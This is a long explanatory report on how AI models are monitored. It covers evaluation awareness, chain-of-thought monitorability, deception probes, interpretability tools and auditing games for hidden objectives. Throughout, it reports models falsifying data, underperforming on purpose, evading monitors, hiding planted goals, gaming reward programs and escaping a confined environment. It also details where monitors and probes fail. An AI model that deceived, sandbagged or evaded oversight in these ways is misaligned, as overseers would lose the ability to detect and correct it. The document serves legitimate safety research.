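Most published measurements count only what models write. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran a near-final version of Astra in six environments designed to bring out deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra so often expressed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had only three days for testing.

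OpenAI also looked for awareness in the replayed Codex tasks. A later OpenAI study of six models compared one test with real use, as the Brazilian magazine Exame describes in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The table lists these figures beside Apollo's.

| Setting | Model | Share with written signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
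| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original Codex conversations | Several models | 0.76% |
| One test in OpenAI's later study | Six models | 57% to 83.7% |
| Real Codex use in the same study | Six models | 4.6% to 23.5% |

Models write that they suspect they are being tested far more often in tests than in real work, so they are responding to some difference between the two. The replays were fairly realistic, though. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI also compared the two models only on tasks where neither had written that it might be in a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags, so the awareness it writes down does not fully explain its better conduct in the replays.

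The figures for real use differ greatly. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a rate of about 0.01% of Codex conversations, counting cases that a human reviewer confirmed. These counts cover different models and use different criteria, so they are not evidence of a single trend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which examines six models with publicly available weights, concludes that no single metric captures the phenomenon.

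Schoen and Nitishinskaya also traced where the awareness comes from. They examined part of the reinforcement learning from the development of OpenAI's earlier model o3. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This part came before any safety training and contained no alignment tests, yet the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. In ordinary engineering tests, the model also reasoned more about how someone would grade or watch its work, a broader habit they call metagaming. They suspect that this habit helps earn rewards in general, in which case more training of this kind would keep producing it.

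Later changes in o3's development are harder to interpret. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of that stretch and release, and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the grader.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour without appearing in the text it writes. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* distinguishes awareness that a model states, awareness that shapes its written reasoning without being stated, and awareness that affects behaviour without influencing the text. Some evidence suggests awareness changes behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing it made covert harmful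 behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. A good test score from an aware model may therefore overstate how well it behaves when it is unaware of a test. OpenAI's tests found more signs of awareness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

### Why hard tasks can force reasoning into text

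If behavioural tests are ambiguous, the operator can look at the reasoning behind the behaviour. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before it has to write something. It can do a longer calculation by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, as people do when they multiply large numbers on paper. When a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, where a monitor can read them. A model may also write out its reasoning on easier tasks, but only because training has made this a habit.

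*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives operators an unusual opportunity, because a monitor can search it for an intent to misbehave. Like every other known method of oversight, this monitoring misses some misconduct, so the paper recommends using it alongside other safeguards. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. For example, a network that can do more steps internally needs to write less, and one that passes numbers back to itself instead of words may not need to write at all. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning could also teach it to conceal that reasoning.

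The argument is strongest for misconduct that takes a lot of thought. An agent that plans a theft over several days probably has to write down parts of the plan, but it can delete a database with one command and hardly any reasoning.

### What the text leaves out

A model may also write at length without mentioning what led to its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

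Anyone relying on the models to mention the hint would have missed its influence in 75% of cases for one model and 61% for the other. Both models date from early 2025. A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, so the result does not show that these models could hide a long plan. The test may also be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness (how well the text reflects the real causes of an answer).

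*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that an operator does not always need a faithful explanation. Suppose an agent writes that it will open the payroll file to check a date, when its real purpose is to copy the salaries. The stated reason is false, but the monitor can still tell from the text that the agent is about to open a file it should not read.

### How researchers score monitorability

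In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of tests for monitorability. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what it did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the facts. In some tests, they run the task with and without a hint to establish the hint's real effect, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the task is a mathematics problem that only a few theorems can solve, and the monitor has to identify which ones the model used. In a third group, the monitor has to determine a property of the result, for instance whether the model cheated on a programming task that it could not solve honestly.

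*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the score for tests of results as the geometric mean of sensitivity, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false alarm rate. In its system card, OpenAI uses the square of this mean, so that

score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate).

A monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. A monitor can't score well just because misconduct is rare, but the score omits information that an operator needs. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20% also scores 0.72, although it misses half as much misconduct as the first and raises twice as many false alarms.

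Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that monitors with access to them did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. They also found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the models of the time. Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarises OpenAI's earlier finding that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a more powerful one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. An operator could therefore gain some transparency by using the small model, but would need extra computing power for every request.

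### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had tested it under ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, and under adversarial conditions, in which testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

OpenAI ran the tests from Guan and colleagues under ordinary conditions and varied what the monitor could see. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra also generally scored lower when the monitor read everything, but it scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI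 compared long chains of thought of equal length.

It remained in two environments. In one, the testers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's text gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Chen and colleagues had found the same kind of omission. The better score for actions is also less reassuring than it looks. Astra's final answers acknowledged outside influences more openly in some tests, but in another it scored higher because it was worse than Sol at concealing a violation that the testers had asked for.

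This decline makes the encouraging result from the replayed Codex tasks less certain, because OpenAI identified misconduct there by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's. Part of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could then be due to weaker detection.

Under adversarial conditions, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, even by monitors built to look for this. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage in secret, it sometimes did so without triggering OpenAI's most urgent alert. A monitor with access to the full record missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had tuned it to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade,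 and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, in some cases OpenAI saw Astra try to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol had not done.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. If that holds, evasion is mostly a risk for misconduct that takes little written reasoning. But the range of such misconduct is growing. Testing by UK AISI suggested that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold. This matters for Korbak and colleagues' argument, because a model that can do more without writing has less need to reveal its steps. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a version of Astra with the reasoning switched off.

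### Control over the chain of thought

Researchers also test whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when asked, for example by solving a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome". They call this ability controllability. A low score is good for the operator, because a model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise its plans either. OpenAI reported low scores in its March 2026 announcement, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models in the study scored below 10%, and reinforcement learning reduced the ability by more than a factor of ten.

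Six months later, OpenAI reported much higher scores for its newer models. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 had followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time, but Sol did so 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier finding. OpenAI was still looking for the cause, but was fairly confident that it had not put significant pressure on the model by grading the chain of thought directly.

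High controllability is more useful as an early warning than as proof that a model evades monitors. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares 12 models and finds that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depends on the instruction and the type of test. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their text were no better at getting past a monitor.

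In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. They call the ability to reason without text and controllability imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that together these measures suggest models are becoming harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

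Astra's architecture has drawn the most public concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, in which information can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in Astra's controllability.

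### How much misconduct monitors miss today

In a recent UK AISI test described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and read records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

Nobody has published an explanation, or the number of records in the comparison. A convincing justification in the reasoning may have led the monitor to accept a violation. The institute also warned that models from the same family may miss the same problems. At the time, OpenAI had asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions didn't, and Guan and colleagues found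 this to be the usual pattern. An operator therefore can't assume that giving a monitor more to read will improve it, and has to test each combination of monitor, model and evidence.

Miss rates in these experiments ranged from almost zero, for a monitor allowed many false alarms, to about half. The experiments do not measure the miss rate for spontaneous misconduct in real use, which nobody can calculate without knowing how much went unnoticed.

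Some evidence from real incidents suggests that monitoring can work quickly. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the record of the Hugging Face intrusion through its new system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their confined environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That system uses probes of internal activity as well as written reasoning and actions, so its success cannot be credited to the text alone. OpenAI also designed it after the intrusion, knowing what had gone wrong.

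Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability they have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how much it narrows down what the model will do. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, which researchers had deliberately made less monitorable by compressing the reasoning text, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. It is still uncertain whether the method would help with a leading model like Astra, whose monitorability nobody meant to reduce.

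*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, rates the chances as "very high" that within a year developers will no longer be able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as they do now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects this monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

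OpenAI similarly expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many forms of misconduct with its current monitoring systems if future generations show comparable declines. It is therefore also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, which would not depend on what the model writes.

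## What can be read from a model's internal activity

A language model's internal activity consists of activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. The numbers come without labels. A probe uses them to answer one question chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits them into parts that people then try to name, and several newer methods translate them into words.

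### How a probe works

Google uses probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them. The simplest kind of probe takes five steps to build:

1. The researchers collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. They run the model on every prompt and record the activations at one layer near the middle of the network.
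3. They multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, which gives a score for each token. The average over all tokens is the score for the prompt.
4. A computer adjusts the weights until attacks tend to score high and harmless prompts low.
5. The researchers use separate examples to choose a threshold. In use, a prompt that scores above it triggers a safeguard.

If a token had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights were 3 and 1, its score would be 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same. Because the model has already computed the activations, the Gemini probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model check each prompt.

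The average in step 3 was a serious weakness, and the simple probe missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. If an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score 10, and the 500,000 tokens of ordinary code around it each score 0, the average is about 0.001. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that takes ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of these attacks. The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same prompts.

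| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that an AI model rewrote as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

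These rates come from tests and may differ in live use. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. It made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, suggests why such combinations help. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each monitor is more likely to catch what the other misses.

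### Probes for deception

Google's probes are meant to detect misuse by users. An operator worried about the model's own conduct needs a probe for something harder to define, such as deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them on situations in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

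Later studies often report a different measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of the behavior it looks for than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by agents that use tools, and its AUROC was 97.9%. But at a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught only 56.8% of the cases, and at 1%, or one false alarm per hundred honest steps, it caught only 18.9%.

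The agents ran on Gemini, but that probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of what the agents had done. A company that rents a model can't see its activations, so it could probe a second model in the same way, but it would learn only how the second model responds to the records, not what happened inside the rented one.

The best results of 2026 come from much larger training sets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the assistant's last statement is false. For example, a tool might report that a file is missing, and the assistant might then claim it found the file. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and compare the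 probe's two scores.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on simulated office work in which an agent had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor running on another model, Kimi K3. The text monitors could not see the chain of thought, which favours the probe in one respect. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the same episodes they used to score it, so the rates could be worse in new situations.

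Probes may improve as models grow. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models and measured their error as 1 minus AUROC. In one test, the probe had to separate true statements about people and places from false ones. For the Qwen2.5 family, the lowest achievable error was approximately

error = 0.15 × N<sup>−0.22</sup>,

where N is the model's size in billions of weights. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion weights. The largest model also needed only 240 labelled examples to get halfway from guessing to its best result, while the smallest needed 8,200. Progress along this curve is slow, though. Halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large, and the rate of improvement differs between families. The test also concerns whether a statement is true, which is easier to establish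 than whether a model means to deceive.

A probe tests for only one thing, and its accuracy can depend on the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny that it had this goal. The model behaved normally with customers on a free plan. When its instructions identified the customer as a business, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When they identified the customer as a free-plan user, it caught only 2%, no better than flagging at random. An auditor who questioned the model only in the free-plan setting would therefore have missed the hidden goal. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free customers may in some sense believe that it has no such goal.

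### Splitting activity into features

Networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have activations, so each concept is spread across many activations that it shares with other concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate these concepts, and researchers don't have to specify in advance what they are looking for. They train it to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and penalise it for using many at once. A person or a language model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives the feature a label, such as "criticism of governments".

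*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the labelling of features as the slowest and least reliable part of the process. Researchers judge a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active, but a label that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

The features don't capture all of the activity. Researchers measure the unexplained part by comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals. If the original numbers are 4, 2 and 1 and the autoencoder produces 4, 2 and 0, the squared error is 1 and the squares of the original numbers add up to 21, so about 5% of the activity is unexplained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up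 to 35% unexplained.

Another way to measure the loss is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and let it continue. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). With activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The features therefore left out much of what made GPT-4 better than that weaker model. Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee a unique explanation, as the experiments on very small circuits showed.

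### Turning activity into text

Some newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary. Anthropic calls one kind an activation oracle. It takes activations from another model as input and answers questions about them. In one demonstration, an oracle found the secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports less encouraging results from tests of publicly released oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and they confidently made things up when the researchers pressed for detail. Many apparent successes could be explained by the oracle inferring the nearby text from the activations and paraphrasing it, without detecting anything beyond that text.

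Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method in which one language model turns activations into a short text and a second rebuilds the activations from that text alone. Comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals provides a check on the text, and training rewards both models for a close match. Researchers don't have to specify what to look for, so the text can mention things they did not expect.

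But a description can be good enough to rebuild the activations and still be partly false, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out. It might say correctly that the model is reading a contract and wrongly that it suspects fraud. If the second model can rebuild the activations almost as well from "contract" alone, training does little to remove the false part. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with a fluent copy in which one to four claims were made false, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

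More training does not fix this. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) says that false claims about the model's input do not become rarer as training continues. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes a different training signal that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could help an auditor, for instance by revealing that a model had made something up without saying so. All the scores improved early in training, but some then fell. These descriptions can suggest what an operator should investigate, but no claim in them is reliable enough to act on without other evidence.

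### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes another way to turn activations into readable text, called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the model's likelihood of producing that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. The result for each word is a pattern of activity that makes the model ready to say it at some point, whether or not it does. Applied to new activations, the lens gives a ranked list of the words the model is ready to say.

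In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" was high on the lens's list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". In another experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The word "orange" appeared in the lens, although the model wrote only the sentence. A chain-of-thought monitor can't detect this kind of thinking.

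Gurnee and colleagues call the activity made up of these patterns the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, and usually no more than about 25 words were meaningfully active at a time. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe holds the small share of brain activity that people can report. However, they take no position on whether models have experiences.

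A small share of the variation in a model's internal activity can strongly affect its answers. The researchers split the model's representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large part. This is also a reason for caution about the percentages for sparse autoencoders, because a method that explains 90% of the activity could still miss the part an auditor needs.

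The lens doesn't show everything the model uses, either. When Claude had to continue a story set in the past, it chose the right tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The lens is therefore probably better at revealing multi-step plans than habits. An operator can't conclude that the model didn't use a piece of information because the word for it is missing. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

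Still, the lens helps detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, which behavioural tests could not do. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the patterns behind those words, the model sometimes showed new malicious tendencies.

### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how useful these tools are by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while a fourth that could only talk to the model did not. The successful teams used sparse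 autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data, so the experiment does not show that examining internal activity would have been enough.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour through example conversations or through invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one was right.

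The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many different openings for texts, which the model under investigation then completed. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models that had the stronger training against confession. One tool meant to push a model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because models then admitted to faults they did not have.

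The investigator sometimes failed to use good internal evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. In another case, features about regulation led the investigator to a model's hidden hostility to AI laws in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. A more capable investigator might make better use of such evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was much less capable than the best models even when they published.

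Newer methods also do well when somebody has planted the objective. Gurnee and colleagues used their lens on a model that, like the one in the first auditing game, had learned to do what flawed scoring programs rate highly, and found the words "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models with planted goals about goals they did and didn't have. On five of the eight, their probes reached AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7%. However, simply comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about its honesty worked about as well on average.

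### Planted objectives and natural ones

A planted objective may be unusually easy to find, because researchers normally add it by briefly training a finished model on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training leaves strong traces in the activations, from which simple tools can identify the subject. An objective that arises by itself would develop alongside everything else the model learns, over a much longer period and from more varied material. Its traces could be spread more thinly, and there may be no earlier version of the model without it for comparison.

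In other ways, planted objectives may be harder to detect. The AuditBench models were specially trained not to confess, while a model that acquired its objective by accident might not have had such training. Success rates ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% across different groups of models, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their versions most resembles a future model with a real hidden goal.

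Hollinsworth and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to a natural case. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and no researcher planted this behaviour for an experiment. Except on the smallest model, the probes separated the most deceptive answers from fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. The researchers left out the answers in between, which made the task easier. Another AI model judged which answers were deceptive, which it could do because the historical facts are public, but there is no comparable record of what a model wants.

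### Nobody has the answer key

The labelling problem is that a detector's accuracy is known only for cases where someone already knows the truth, but operators most need a detector when nobody knows the truth.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is a serious problem, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera, and a thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI system may know about the theft even though the footage looks normal. The owners therefore train a "reporter", a program that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions about what the system knows. They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer.

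Two kinds of reporter would pass that training, one that reports what the AI system knows and one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. If the owners use 10,000 cases in which the footage is accurate, both reporters answer all of them correctly. They differ only once a thief fools the camera, when the first reports that the diamond is gone and the second reports that it is safe. The owners can add cases in which they staged a theft themselves, but a reporter could still fail on a trick that is too clever for them to stage. Similarly, a deception probe trained on lies that people can recognise might learn to detect what looks like a lie to people.

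Even the simple cases are difficult to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three reasons why a false answer in a detector test may not be a lie. The answer may be a reflex, as in a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It may also be role-play. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

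The doubt about role-play also applies to the insider trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. Their probe detected 95% to 99% of the responses labeled deceptive, but in some of those responses the model may have been playing a dishonest character as instructed. It is uncertain whether the probe would also detect a model that deceived its operator for its own purposes.

Labels taken from the chain of thought have a different flaw, which is that they miss deception the model doesn't write down. Suppose a model deceives its operator 100 times and its chain of thought reveals this in 60 cases. If only those 60 are labeled deceptive, a detector that catches all 100 will appear to raise 40 false alarms, while one that reacts only to written admissions will appear perfect despite missing 40% of the deception.

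Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. But they still have to know what it believes. One of their models was supposed to underperform in mathematics and deny it, and their probe could hardly tell its denials from honest ones (AUROC 63%). The AUROC rose to 93% when they included an example of the bad behaviour in the conversation. They argue that the model may not have known about its tendency without the example, in which case its denials were sincere and the probe was right. If it did know, the probe failed. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tested detectors on several of the same models, raises the same concern about earlier studies, whose models may not have held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

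An operator can learn a detector's false alarm rate in real use fairly well by investigating what it flags, but not its miss rate. Published miss rates come from staged cases, and the operator has to judge how closely these resemble a danger it has never seen.

### How far interpretability can go

Two essays from spring 2025 set out opposing expectations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, compared the eventual goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to have methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in models. He cited an experiment in which several teams found a planted fault, some with the help of interpretability tools.

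Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that interpretability tools make too many errors and leave too much unexplained, and that failing to find deception never proves there is none. He did not expect behavioural methods to be fully reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Nanda also co-wrote the study by Smith and colleagues, so its warnings about labels are not independent support for his position.

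Amodei was right about the pace of progress. In early 2025, researchers had deception probes that worked in a few settings. By late 2026, probes were screening requests to Gemini, and a probe could detect sabotage in simulations better than text monitors could. The Jacobian lens could also show that a model had recognised a test without saying so. Larger models have so far been easier to probe, but their chains of thought have become harder to monitor.

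The evidence on reliability favours Nanda. The probe that caught 94% of false denials in one setting caught 2% in another, and fluent descriptions of activations include claims that current checks cannot distinguish from false ones. The best tools in AuditBench did not read the model's internal activity. The models in these tests also had not learned to evade the detectors, but a model might learn to if its developer used a detector's output in training.

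The two positions disagree less about what an operator should do now. Reading internal activity takes few resources and catches some misconduct that other monitors miss, so operators with access to it have good reason to use it. Signs of misconduct can justify an investigation or a halt. Finding no such signs is much weaker evidence, and no published method can yet use that result to prove that a model has no hidden goal.

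## How monitoring errors add up when many agents are running

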